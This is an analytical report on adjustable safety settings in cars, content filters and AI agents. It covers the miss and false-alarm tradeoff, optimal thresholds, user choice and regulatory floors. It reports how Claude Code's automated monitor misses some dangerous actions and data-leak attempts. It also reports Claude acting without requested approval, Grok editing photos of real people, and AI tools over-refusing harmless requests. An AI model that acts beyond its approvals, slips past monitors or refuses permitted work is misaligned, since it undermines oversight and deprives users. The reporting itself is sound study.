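# User-adjustable safety settings and who chooses weaker protection

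## What a safety setting does and what lowering it costs

A safety setting is any control that lets a user change how strongly a product protects them or other people. Such settings exist in cars, web filters, browsers and phones, and more recently in AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer for someone. Some products give everyone the same protection, while others leave the level partly or wholly to the user, who can choose less than the maker recommends. Whether that freedom is a good idea depends on who uses it, why they use it, and what the controls change.

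Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist*, a chapter of the US owner's manual for the Model S, describes a forward collision warning that sounds a chime and highlights the vehicle ahead in red when a frontal crash looks likely. The driver can set the warning to Early, Medium or Late, or turn it Off. Medium is the default, the setting that applies if the user does nothing.

Content filters have similar controls. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers using its Gemini models, lists five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content, and "jailbreak" prompts meant to get around the filters. Each category has four levels. "Block most" stops anything with a low, medium or high probability of being unsafe, "Block some" stops medium and high, "Block few" stops only high, and "Off" removes the filter. The default is Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models because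 Google considers them safe enough without the filter. A few kinds of content, such as material that endangers children, stay blocked at every level. The developer of an app chooses the level for its users.

The third example is Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. It has several permission modes. In Manual mode, the agent asks the user for approval (an approval prompt) before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions instead of the user, which this report calls automated review. A mode called bypassPermissions removes nearly all prompts and checks (auto-approve). Anthropic announced in August 2026 that automated review would become the default on individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). At the time, a quarter of interactive sessions started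 with the checks off.

### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

Most such controls rely on a detector and a threshold. The detector estimates how dangerous the current moment, sentence or command is, and the system warns, blocks or asks for confirmation when that estimate reaches the threshold. Lowering protection therefore means raising the threshold. A driver who picks Late gets a warning only once a crash has become more likely, and picking Off is equivalent to setting a threshold that no estimate can reach.

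The system can make two kinds of error. In a miss, it stays silent or lets an action through despite a real danger. A false alarm is a warning, block or question when there is no danger. A very late warning is close to a miss, since it may leave no time to brake. Moving the threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues distinguish between an alarm's ability to tell danger from safety and the position of its threshold. Technology limits that ability and users can do little about it, but they can move the threshold with a tap.

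A hypothetical detector shows what the tap does. It gives every moment on the road a danger score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Harmless moments average 0 and dangerous ones 2, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the two kinds of moment cleanly. With the threshold at 1, the detector misses 16% of dangerous moments and gives a false alarm in 16% of harmless ones. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts false alarms to about 2% but increases misses to 50%. Lowering it to 0 cuts misses to about 2% but increases false alarms to 50%.

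Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports such figures for a working product. The product's automated review starts with a quick check that is instructed to err towards blocking. On its own, that check stopped 8.5% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower check then reviews whatever the quick one flagged. With both in place, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The 17% is rough because it is based on only 52 dangerous actions, but misses also rose, from 1.8% to 5.7%, on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The slower check works through a chain of reasoning before deciding, which makes it a better detector, so adding it does more than shift the threshold. Even so, it could not have reduced misses, because it can release flagged actions but cannot block any others.

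The tradeoff between misses and false alarms holds only while the detector stays the same, so it may not apply to a choice among Claude Code's modes. When a user moves from manual prompts to automated review, an automated detector replaces the person reading the prompts, and that change can reduce both kinds of error or increase both.

### The best threshold

Where, then, should the threshold lie? Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, work this out for cars. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_fa the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct warnings and correct silence cost nothing. If the system stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. If it warns, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fa. It should therefore warn when

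p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_fa

and solving for p gives the best threshold:

p* = C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

As an illustration, Motro and colleagues suggest that an unnoticed collision might be 10 times as bad as a false alarm. If so, the car should warn whenever the probability of a crash exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A ratio of 10 seems much too low when the false alarm is only a chime and the collision causes an injury.

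The best setting depends only on the ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which treats the same problem for classifiers in general, notes that multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best decisions unchanged. Nobody has to put a dollar value on a crash, then, only to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. Elkan also points out that it can be right to act on a danger that is probably not there, which many users of alarms find hard to accept. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment even though it is most likely honest.

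Gemini's block levels fit this scheme only in part. Google's filter blocks content based on the probability that it is unsafe, not on how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, a sentence about a robot punching the speaker may get a higher probability than one about a robot slashing the speaker up, although many people would call the slashing worse. The level thus sets a threshold for p. Developers can account for the costs only when they choose the level, and the same level applies to mild and grave harms in a category.

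The simple formula also assumes that a warning about a real danger makes the harm vanish. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, a paper on detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke, gives the general form. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) assigns a cost to all four outcomes, including C_hit for a correct warning and C_quiet for correct silence:

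p* = (C_fa − C_quiet) / ((C_fa − C_quiet) + (C_miss − C_hit))

On the danger side, the best threshold depends on C_miss − C_hit, the harm that the warning prevents. In the paper's calculations, the best threshold falls from 38% to 22% as the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%. Under the general formula, a driver's skill can justify a weaker setting. If a driver would have braked in time in half of the cases without the warning, the warning prevents half as much harm and the best threshold roughly doubles. This holds only if the driver really would have braked.

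### Different reasons for the same setting

Four imaginary drivers show how little one can infer from a setting. For Anna, a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, counting the harm to everybody. The formula gives 1/1,001, so her car should warn her when the probability of a crash is above about 0.1%. Of the warnings given right at that threshold, only about one in a thousand is about a real danger, which is appropriate given how much worse a miss is for her.

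Ben's true ratio is 100, perhaps because he reacts quickly without help or finds the chime unusually distracting. His car should warn him when the risk is above 1/101, or about 1%.

Clara has the same costs as Anna, but she believes danger is a tenth as likely as it really is. She wants a warning when she thinks the probability is above 0.1%, which happens only when the real probability is above 1%. She therefore chooses Ben's threshold, although Anna's would be best for her.

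David's misses and false alarms also do the same harm as Anna's, and he judges the danger correctly. But he ignores the two thirds of the harm in a crash that would fall on other people, so he counts a miss as about 333 false alarms and picks a threshold of about 0.3%. If nine tenths of the harm fell on others and he ignored it, he too would pick 1%.

| Driver | True cost of a miss, in false alarms | What the driver gets wrong | Threshold chosen | Best threshold |
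|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1,000 | nothing | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ben | 100 | nothing | 1% | 1% |
| Clara | 1,000 | sees a tenth of the danger | 1% | 0.1% |
| David | 1,000 | ignores two thirds of the harm | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Suppose the probability of a crash is 0.5% at some moment. With the threshold at 1%, the car gives no warning. For Ben, the expected harm of no warning equals half a false alarm, while that of a warning is almost one whole false alarm, so he is better off without it. For Clara, the expected harm of no warning equals five false alarms, so she would be better off with a warning, even though the car, the setting and the crash risk are the same.

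A manufacturer who sees only that both cars are set to 1% cannot tell whether a driver chose that setting out of good judgement, overconfidence or disregard for others. These causes can also combine: a driver who ignores two thirds of the harm and underestimates the danger threefold ends up at 0.9%. If a deadline makes every interruption ten times as bad for Anna, her ratio drops to 100 until the deadline has passed, but the setting she chose during that time may well stay in place afterwards.

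The arithmetic is too simple because it treats every false alarm as equally harmful and every warning as equally heeded. Botzer and colleagues cite earlier reports of operators who stopped responding to alarms because too many were unjustified, and Anthropic describes approval fatigue, where people approve prompts without reading them because there are so many. Where this happens, each further false alarm also makes people less likely to heed later warnings, so the strictest available setting may not prevent the most harm.

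It is also unclear whether people can find their best threshold when they try. Botzer and colleagues had 72 engineering students play quality inspectors, who accepted or rejected products based on a red or green signal and could adjust the signal's threshold. The experimenters told everyone how common faults were and the penalty for each error, which was either 50 points for a miss and 120 for a false alarm or the reverse. Swapping the penalties moved the best threshold by 1.7 units on the experiment's scale, but the students moved theirs by less than half a unit. One group also saw how often a red or green signal would be correct at each threshold. That group responded almost ideally to the frequency of faults but still too little to the penalties.

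The participants were students playing for a few dollars, so the result is limited evidence about drivers. But they could see the probabilities and costs on the screen, which no driver can. A wrong setting also does not necessarily hurt performance much. Botzer and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Lehto and others in which participants moved the threshold the wrong way about 30% of the time, yet did nearly as well as people whose threshold was automatically set to the optimum.

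Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, write that users have difficulty working out the correct setting, especially because they react strongly to false alarms, and difficulty collecting the information they would need. For example, a driver may hear an unnecessary chime every week but never in their life have a crash that the system missed.

### Ways in which a setting can be adjustable

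The simplest control is a switch with two positions. A graded control, like the collision warning or the Gemini filter, lets people avoid some false alarms without giving up all protection. If the collision warning had only an on/off switch, a driver who would have been content with Late might choose Off. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for AI agents and tried out five commercial agents. They found something like this lack of a middle setting in the commercial agents, which tended towards either frequent prompts or an automated review that users could hardly see into or control. In OpenAI's Codex, for instance, users could turn automated review on or off only for all tools in a session at once.

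An override suspends protection for one occasion without changing the lasting setting. A Tesla driver who accelerates hard during automatic emergency braking cancels only that braking. Some of the agent systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed borrow the choice between "Always", "Once" and "Never" from mobile phones, and "Once" is an override. Overrides are useful because the ratio of costs changes from case to case. Approving a fraudulent payment costs Elkan's bank the amount of the payment, so a threshold that suits small purchases is wrong for large ones.

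Some settings return to the default each time the product starts. Tesla's manuals differ on this even for a single feature, the collision warning. In the US edition, the driver's choice stays until the driver changes it. The Philippine edition for the Model 3 allows Off, but the warning returns to Medium at the next drive. The Dutch edition for the Model S has no Off option, and any change resets to Medium at the start of each drive. The Dutch version therefore combines a reset with a floor, the weakest protection a user is allowed to choose. A reset means Ben needs a few taps each drive to restore his choice, but it also keeps Clara from driving for years with a setting she chose on one irritated afternoon.

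Someone other than the user can also lock a setting. Parents do this with web filters, and Anthropic lets a company's administrators remove automated review, auto-approve or both from the modes employees can select.

A setting's label can also mislead users about the protection they have. Michael and Roesner found that Anthropic's Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking, for example by creating an email draft, even though the permission was set to "Needs approval". The user then has weaker protection than they chose and no way to notice.

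### Where the views part

Some people think users should set the threshold themselves because they know the downsides they face better than any designer can. Michael and Roesner give an example that fits this view. A rule that lets an AI agent send passport details only to recognised airlines is too strict for a customer of a small travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants the details sent anywhere. Others think products need a minimum level of protection because too many weak settings come from people like Clara and David. Still others would leave every option open and rely on defaults, resets and careful design to keep most people at a sensible level.

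Much of this disagreement is about facts. If the people who turn protection down are mostly like Ben, a floor does harm and prevents little. Whether they are depends on self-selection (users sorting themselves into stronger or weaker protection, so that the groups differ before the protection has any effect) and on overconfidence (rating one's own skill, or the safety of one's situation, higher than the facts support). People also disagree about risk compensation, which is behaving less carefully because one feels better protected. If it is strong, a strict setting achieves less than the formula suggests, and a person who turns the warning off may drive with more care. Other open questions are how far weak settings reflect a workload or a deadline rather than a lasting preference, and how many users ever change the default. All three views also depend on whether stricter settings prevent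 accidents and losses in ordinary use, where people can ignore a warning as easily as they can turn it off.

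## The case for letting users decide

People who want users to control their own protection start from the fact that users differ. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh make this argument about social media in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2026). They interviewed 12 people who found ordinary posts distressing because of a phobia, a trauma or something else in their lives. A woman they call Aisha saw a friend's pregnancy announcement soon after having a miscarriage. A man they call Rex was recovering from binge-eating disorder and could not look at his friends' photos without seeing food. Another participant, who has a severe phobia of centipedes, saw a picture of one and threw the phone so hard that it broke.

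No platform would remove pregnancy announcements for everyone, and Aisha would not want it to. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh call the search for a universal boundary of harmful content "inherently flawed". Their browser extension lets users describe in their own words what they want to avoid, then blurs, repaints or rewrites only that part of a post. In two user studies, the extension increased people's sense of agency and safety. In the formula for the best threshold, the harm from a miss is far greater for Aisha than for her friends, and only she knows how much greater.

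### What people want from their own controls

For *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023), Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 social media users for about 80 minutes each. The participants tried four controls on a simulated feed of 30 tweets, 20 of which were at least mildly toxic. One was a word filter, which hid every post containing a word on the user's list. Another was an on/off switch for toxicity. The other two were five-level sliders, one setting how toxic a post had to be before it disappeared and the other setting how much of the toxic content to remove.

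Most participants preferred the sliders to the switch. One said the switch left the feed "way too overly positive". Many were reluctant to filter strictly because they feared missing something. A woman who had received rape threats wanted to keep seeing threatening posts, since they might warn her of danger offline. An Australian pointed out that a swear word many filters would block is usually harmless where he lives. Others mentioned slurs that minority groups have reclaimed and use among themselves. A single threshold for everybody cannot account for these differences in preference and context.

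The main objection is that people can know what they need but be unable to express it through a slider. Participants found "toxicity" vague, and some saw no difference between neighbouring levels. One said it was hard to specify in advance what would bother him. Word filters required users to think of every offensive word and its misspellings, and one woman disliked having to type a slur to block it. The effort also put people off. A participant who used social media to relax during her lunch break did not want to spend it "customizing or engineering", and another said he would be too tired after work to click through so many options.

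Defenders of user choice can reply that better design would solve much of this. Participants asked for clear definitions, ready-made word lists and examples of what each level would hide, and many were willing to spend time on their settings. However, Jhaver and colleagues had selected people who seemed likely to benefit from such tools, so the participants' willingness may be unusual. The paper also cites a representative survey of 983 US adults, in which a narrow majority (52%) preferred a personal setting to platform-wide moderation for hate speech. Even with personal settings, whoever picks the default still decides for everyone who never opens the settings.

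### Herley's arithmetic

False alarms take up time, and Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, tried to work out how much. Security experts often complained that users were too lazy to follow advice about passwords and suspicious websites. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that ignoring the advice was rational. Everyone who follows it pays in effort every day, while only the few people who would otherwise have become victims gain anything. Suppose that an attack does harm H to each victim and that the advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp. On average, following it is worthwhile only if

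yearly cost of following the advice < Δp × H

Herley's main example is phishing, in which criminals set up fake websites to steal passwords. Experts told users to check web addresses for signs of a fake. Herley used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim lost 10 hours, or 600 minutes, dealing with the consequences. The average loss was therefore 0.0037 × 600, or about 2.2 minutes per user per year. Checking addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year. Even if the checks had prevented all phishing, they would have taken 164 times as much time as they saved. To avoid a net loss of time, users would have had to spend no more than about a third of a second a day on them.

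Herley also made the comparison in dollars. He valued the time of the roughly 180 million American adults online at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. If each spent a minute a day following the advice, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year. Victims lost time worth $96 million and about $60 million in stolen money, most of which banks reimbursed. Together, these losses were about 1% of the cost of the advice. Herley objects that such advice treats users' time as free, although one hour from every American adult online was worth $2.6 billion.

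The same reasoning applies to a safety setting. A warning that interrupts someone three times a day for five seconds takes 91 minutes a year. If it removes a 1% yearly chance of some harm, that harm must be at least as bad as losing 150 hours or so to justify the interruptions. A serious car crash is easily that bad, but a stolen password that takes 10 hours to sort out is not.

The argument relies on weak data from around 2007 to 2009, and Herley himself says that nobody knew how often most attacks succeeded. A more serious problem is that browsers, banks and users were already taking precautions in the period the 0.37% describes. The figure limits what one more precaution could achieve, but it does not show what would happen if people dropped the ones they had, so someone who turns off a working filter cannot rely on it.

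Like David, the driver who ignored the harm to others, a user whose bank refunds every theft has little reason to be careful. But Herley's totals include the stolen money that banks refunded, and the benefit of following the advice still falls far short of the effort it takes. He argued that anyone who asks for users' time should first show that people who follow the advice fare better, by enough to justify the effort. A note at the end of the paper warns against reading it as a case for ignoring security advice.

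### When a filter blocks harmless requests

A content filter's false alarm can also stop people from saying or making something. For *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues at the University of Chicago read the moderation policies of 14 AI tools that generate text or images, then analysed 130 Reddit posts, with 3,839 comments, about six of the tools.

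Users reported that filters blocked harmless requests in five of the six tools. One user could not ask for a "headshot", meaning a portrait, presumably because the word also describes a shooting. Another found that an image generator refused to show Batman marrying Catwoman but accepted a wedding between two other comic-book heroes. Writers of horror and fantasy ran into rules against violence. A former user of ChatGPT's image generator described not trying ideas for fear of triggering a warning, and had eventually stopped using it. Only five of the 14 policies clearly described a way to appeal without taking legal action, and most of those appeals covered account restrictions, not blocked requests.

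*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found similar problems in a systematic test using mainly Wikipedia articles. Refusals that cited content policy increased markedly with OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model at the time, even though encyclopedia articles rarely break such rules. The models also gave inconsistent reasons for refusing similar material.

The Reddit study cannot be used to estimate how common wrongful blocks are, because Gao and colleagues found the posts by searching for words such as "censor", "ban" and "block", which favours complaints. The same discussions also contain praise for the filters, including from one user who was glad that ChatGPT's image generator refused to make fake pornographic pictures of real people. The main objection to letting users loosen such filters is that the slider would be available to someone who wants to humiliate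 a former partner as well as to a novelist who wants a violent scene.

The University of Chicago's own account of the study lists clearer rules, useful explanations and better appeals among the recommendations, but does not mention thresholds that users set themselves. It also recommends warnings instead of outright blocks where possible, which would leave the final decision to the user. Relying on a warning seems reasonable for a horror story that only its author will read, but is much harder to defend for a realistic picture of another person.

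### Protection that people will leave on

Strict protection achieves nothing if people turn it off, so a weaker setting that they tolerate may do more good. The best figures on this are for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), a system that identifies the speed limit and warns the driver or slows the car. The European Union has required it in all new cars sold since July 2024, but the United States has no such rule. *ISA in the USA?* (Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) surveyed 1,802 American drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation. Each driver read about one of three versions, assigned at random: a warning, an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the foot, or a limiter that stops the car from accelerating further.

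| Share of drivers who would | Warning | Pedal that pushes back | Speed limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept it at 1–2 mph over the limit | 33% | 30% | 25% |
| accept it at 5 mph over | 52% | 39% | 34% |
| accept it at 10 mph over | 79% | 58% | 54% |
| keep it turned on | 61% | 48% | 45% |

European rules allow almost no tolerance, requiring a speed warning once a car has been at the speed limit for six seconds. Reagan and Cicchino expect the same rule would lead many Americans to stop using the warning system.

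These figures suggest why an adjustable tolerance might work better than any fixed one. If drivers who accept a strict warning also accept a looser one, a warning fixed at 1–2 mph over the limit would suit only a third of drivers, while one fixed at 10 mph would suit 79%. But the 10 mph warning would give that third less protection than they were willing to accept. An adjustable warning would let them choose 1–2 mph, while another fifth could choose 5 mph and about another quarter 10 mph.

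A warning at 10 mph over the limit does nothing about milder speeding. Reagan and Cicchino think it would still prevent some crashes, since very high speeds are the most deadly, but they do not know how many. If everyone who accepts a warning uses it and nobody else does, the 10 mph version prevents more crashes overall than the strict 1–2 mph version as long as it prevents at least 42% as many per user. Adjustability also weakens protection for some drivers, who would have put up with a warning at 1–2 mph but will choose 10 mph when they can.

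A popular safety system can prevent fewer crashes than a less popular one. Reagan and Cicchino cite estimates by Lai and others of what each kind of ISA would achieve if every car had it. A warning would reduce injury crashes by 3%, a system that slows the car but allows an override by 12%, and one without an override by 29%. If the benefit is proportional to the share of drivers who keep the system on, the overridable limiter would prevent about 5.4% of injury crashes, three times the warning's 1.8%, even though fewer drivers would use it.

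The survey also does not show that adjustability makes people more willing to use ISA. All three descriptions said that drivers could choose a tolerance of up to 10 mph, so no group had a fixed setting for comparison. Most respondents had probably never driven with ISA, and Reagan and Cicchino mention several studies in which drivers liked it better after trying it. Wide acceptance also does not help much if dangerous drivers are the ones who don't use ISA, and other research finds that fast drivers use it least.

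Still, the argument holds even if adjustability itself isn't popular. Reagan and Cicchino expect American versions of ISA to allow overrides for the foreseeable future, and about half of the drivers who read about the pedal or the limiter said they would override it frequently. As long as drivers can override the system, designers have to offer one that drivers will accept.

### What adults may decide for themselves

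The arguments so far depend on results, so evidence could overturn them. Another argument is that adults are entitled to decide what they see and which risks they run, even if they sometimes choose badly. A video of a beheading had troubled one of Jhaver and colleagues' participants, but he did not want a filter to hide such things, because nobody would shield him from the subject if it came up at a party. A comedian from India objected to leaving the decision to "a team of majority white guys in some corner of the world". On this view, the carmaker may tell Clara, the driver who underestimates danger, that she has picked the wrong threshold, but it may not overrule her.

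British law gives adults a limited version of this right. The Online Safety Act 2023 places extra duties on the largest platforms, known as Category 1 services, such as Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat (SCL, *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act*). According to Ofcom's *Summary of each section* (2026), a guide to the communications regulator's draft rules, these platforms must give adults tools to control their exposure to abuse, incitement to hatred, and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The tools can either make such posts less likely to appear or alert users to them, for example by blurring them. Platforms must also let adults filter out users who have not verified their identity.

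The Act requires platforms to offer these tools, but nobody has to use them. Platforms must make them easy to find and must ask adults at the earliest opportunity whether they want to keep or change the default. The Act's separate duties to protect children cover the same kinds of content. Under the draft rules, a platform that bans all four kinds of content in its terms of service does not have to offer the filters and alerts aimed at them. Its users then have no such filter for posts that appear despite the ban.

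The detailed rules were still drafts in late 2026. Ofcom's *Update on Online Safety implementation plans* (2025) explains that it rearranged its timetable after a court judgment. Ofcom published the register of platforms and the draft code on 10 July 2026, and its consultation closed on 2 October. Mondaq's *Ofcom's roadmap for the Online Safety Act 2023* gives mid-2027 as the target for final decisions.

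The British tools mostly let people add protection to what a platform already provides, so they are weak support for a right to remove it. Jhaver and colleagues suggest that tools for adding protection could also help people who want less of it, because platforms might leave up more borderline posts if users could easily hide them.

Critics often object that some users cannot exercise this right. Two of Jhaver and colleagues' participants pointed out that children and people with little technical knowledge may be unable to set up their own filters, and most participants thought platforms should remove the worst content whatever users choose. Supporters of user choice can accept that minimum and still want users to control everything else. Harm to others is a more difficult objection for them to answer. One participant argued that hiding a post from himself was not censorship because everyone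 else could still see it. A driver who turns off a speed warning cannot make the same argument, because the change also affects people crossing the road.

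## The case for limits on how far users can lower protection

The case for limits begins with the harm a driver's choice of safety setting can do to pedestrians. The setting that suits a driver best can be the wrong one once harm to everyone is counted. A driver who underestimates danger picks the wrong setting even for themselves. Some people conclude that users should not be able to turn off certain protections. Others would set a minimum level of protection and let users choose freely above it.

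### Harm to people who did not choose

A dispute over car brakes in the United States gives an idea of how much weaker protection can harm other people. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, issued a rule requiring future cars to have automatic emergency braking, which stops or slows a car when a crash is imminent. Toyota and Volkswagen asked the agency to accept systems that still hit the obstacle at up to 10 km/h (6 mph) in tests. NHTSA refused. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) gives the estimates behind that decision. Even at 5 mph or less, a pedestrian hit by a car has an estimated 75% chance of a minor injury, a 4% chance of a moderate one and a 1% chance of something worse. Allowing such contact with pedestrians would lead to an estimated 2,192 more minor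 injuries, 31 more moderate ones, 3 more serious ones and one more death nationwide each year.

The carmakers were arguing about a test standard, not a user's setting, but nearly all of these injuries would happen to people outside the car. David, the imaginary driver who disregards others, ignored two thirds of the harm in a crash. He would ignore almost all of the harm in a collision with a pedestrian, so a few annoying false alarms would be enough for him to turn the system off.

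The law already gives drivers some reason to care about pedestrians, as defenders of user choice can point out. Someone who injures a pedestrian may face a lawsuit, higher insurance premiums or prosecution. A driver who expected to pay for all the harm would choose the same threshold as Anna, but insurance spreads the cost over many drivers, and a court may never learn which setting the car was on. Liability also comes after the injury, and it works worst when someone dies, because money can't make up for that harm.

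Tesla's driving profiles are a newer example of the same issue. They let drivers using the company's supervised self-driving system choose how assertively the car drives. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the others. After reports of cars exceeding the speed limit in this profile, NHTSA said it was asking Tesla for more information and stressed that the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible. The request was not a finding that the profile is dangerous. But holding the driver responsible does little to protect people in nearby cars, who share the risk without knowing which profile the driver chose.

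With Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, the user bore almost none of the harm. xAI's image generator had offered a "spicy" mode for adult material since August 2025. Around the turn of the year, users on the social network X found that Grok would also edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to put them in bikinis or other revealing clothes. In January 2026, X first restricted image editing to paying subscribers. After an outcry and official investigations in several countries, X announced that Grok would no longer make such edits of real people for anyone.

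Restricting the feature to subscribers could not solve the problem, because a user's willingness to pay has no bearing on whether the person in the photograph agreed. Many of these users were not mistaken about their own interests, so better labels or clearer warnings would not have changed their minds. Removing the choice is easiest to defend in cases like this. The block inconveniences some people, such as those who want to edit their own holiday pictures, but it does not affect fiction or invented characters.

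### Harm that nobody can undo, and children

A user who sets protection too low can often learn from the result. If a loose spam filter lets in too much junk, its owner can tighten it the next day. But this doesn't work when the first bad result is irreversible, as with a fatal crash, a deleted archive or an intimate picture that has spread online. Learning is even harder when the harm is rare. If a weak setting leads to disaster once in a thousand years of use, 99% of the people who choose it will see nothing go wrong in ten years, and their experience will seem to confirm that they chose well.

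Irreversible harm is a reason for strictness only if a false alarm does less damage than a missed danger. This is clearly true of a warning chime but less clear for automatic braking, because a car that brakes hard for no reason on a motorway may be hit from behind. Carmakers raised this risk with NHTSA, which replied that they had not shown how many extra false alarms its standard would cause, or that allowing low-speed contact would avoid them.

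The argument that adults may decide for themselves does not cover children. A twelve-year-old may not understand what a setting does, and many products cannot tell who is changing it. Latitude's AI storytelling game, AI Dungeon, offers three levels: Safe, Moderate and Mature. According to Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?*, players who want Mature must confirm that they are at least 18. A child can do this as easily as an adult. Children can also be the victims of an adult's choice, as some were with Grok. Supporters of user choice rarely object to a fixed limit in such cases.

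### A brake without an off switch

The American rule on automatic emergency braking goes further than most in limiting drivers' choice. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, whose current text is in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, prohibits manufacturers from providing a control that puts the system into a mode in which it would fail the standard's tests. Manufacturers may let automatic braking switch off in low-range four-wheel drive, in a "tow mode", or when another vehicle system would interfere with it. They may also fit a secure off control to vehicles owned by law enforcement agencies. Automatic braking must turn back on at the next start, unless the driver had selected a low-range mode for slow off-road driving.

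The same rule lets drivers adjust the collision warning, but the government can test the car in any setting available to them. Even when set to warn as late as possible, the car must warn the driver, then brake by itself and avoid the collision. The rule therefore gives drivers no choice over braking and sets a minimum for the warning. The Off option in Tesla's American manual appears to fall below that minimum.

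Volkswagen and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, asked NHTSA to allow an off switch for automatic braking. They said the system could be a nuisance or a danger on racetracks, in parades, when driving off-road around obstacles, and in cycling races where support cars stay close to the riders. The alliance added that a kayak on the roof could stick out over the windscreen and trigger the brakes. NHTSA replied that a well-designed system would recognise the kayak and adjust, and that a car made for public roads must meet the minimum standard for those roads even if its owner also races it.

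The petitioners also had figures from Europe, where drivers can switch emergency braking off. Among more than 30,000 vehicles, drivers had done so on less than 0.005% of 12 million trips, or at most about 600. The carmakers took this as evidence that a switch would reduce safety very little. NHTSA was not persuaded, because roads and driving habits differ between Europe and the United States and the petitioners had no evidence that Americans would behave the same way. Its caution is reasonable, but it offered no American figures of its own. The European figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what kind of trips these were. Switching off the braking on a racetrack does no harm to the public, but even 600 fast drives through towns without it would be a concern.

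Without a switch, the driver has no remedy for a system that brakes when it shouldn't, so banning the switch makes sense only if false alarms are rare. The rule limits false alarms through testing. In one test, a car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers holes in the road, and automatic braking is allowed to add only slightly to the driver's own braking. This test covers few of the situations a car may meet, and the agency was counting on the technology to improve.

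NHTSA has since become less confident. On 24 November 2026 it proposed extending the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* quotes the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, as saying, "The technology has not progressed as much as expected". Tests of 2025 models had shown that cars still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, which are the problems an off switch would let a driver avoid.

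Delay also has drawbacks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports NHTSA's estimate that the whole rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. That estimate covers better braking in every car, and nobody has worked out how much of it depends on the ban on off switches. The carmakers' alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposed extension an unnecessary delay that endangers everyone on the road. The ban has been adopted but does not yet bind any manufacturer.

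### The car that would not start

People may resist a protection they cannot turn off. Under a federal rule, most cars of the 1974 model year had a seat-belt interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. More people wore belts in these cars, but many owners hated the device. Even a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting. Some owners disconnected the interlock, and others fastened the belt and sat on it.

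In October 1974, little more than a year after the first of these cars went on sale, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks. It also prohibited the agency from requiring belt buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds, and that restriction lasted until 2012. The backlash against the interlock therefore weakened a much milder measure too. Americans might have been better protected if NHTSA had required only a persistent buzzer from the start.

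John Bozzella, the president of the carmakers' alliance, predicts a similar reaction to the braking rule. Harris and colleagues quote him as saying that it will "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The comparison is limited because the interlock required drivers to act on every trip, while emergency braking does nothing until a crash seems imminent. A belt also mainly protects the wearer, so drivers could see the interlock as meddling in their own affairs. Emergency braking protects the child who runs into the road, so it is much harder to campaign against. But if the brakes often engage for no reason, drivers may not care whom the system is meant to protect.

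A maker or regulator that removes a choice must consider that people can disable the device, buy a different product or vote for someone who promises to abolish the restriction. A minimum level of protection reduces this risk because it gives most people something close to what they want.

### How much freedom to leave

Economists study this problem as delegation, in which one party sets limits and another, who knows more about the case at hand, chooses within them. Holmström laid out the problem in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984). Melumad and Shibano solved a version of it in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (1991), where "no transfers" means that the party setting the limits cannot pay the other to choose well. Makers of safety settings usually cannot pay users to choose well either. Alonso and Matouschek worked out more generally when a simple limit is the best rule in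 *Optimal Delegation* (2008).

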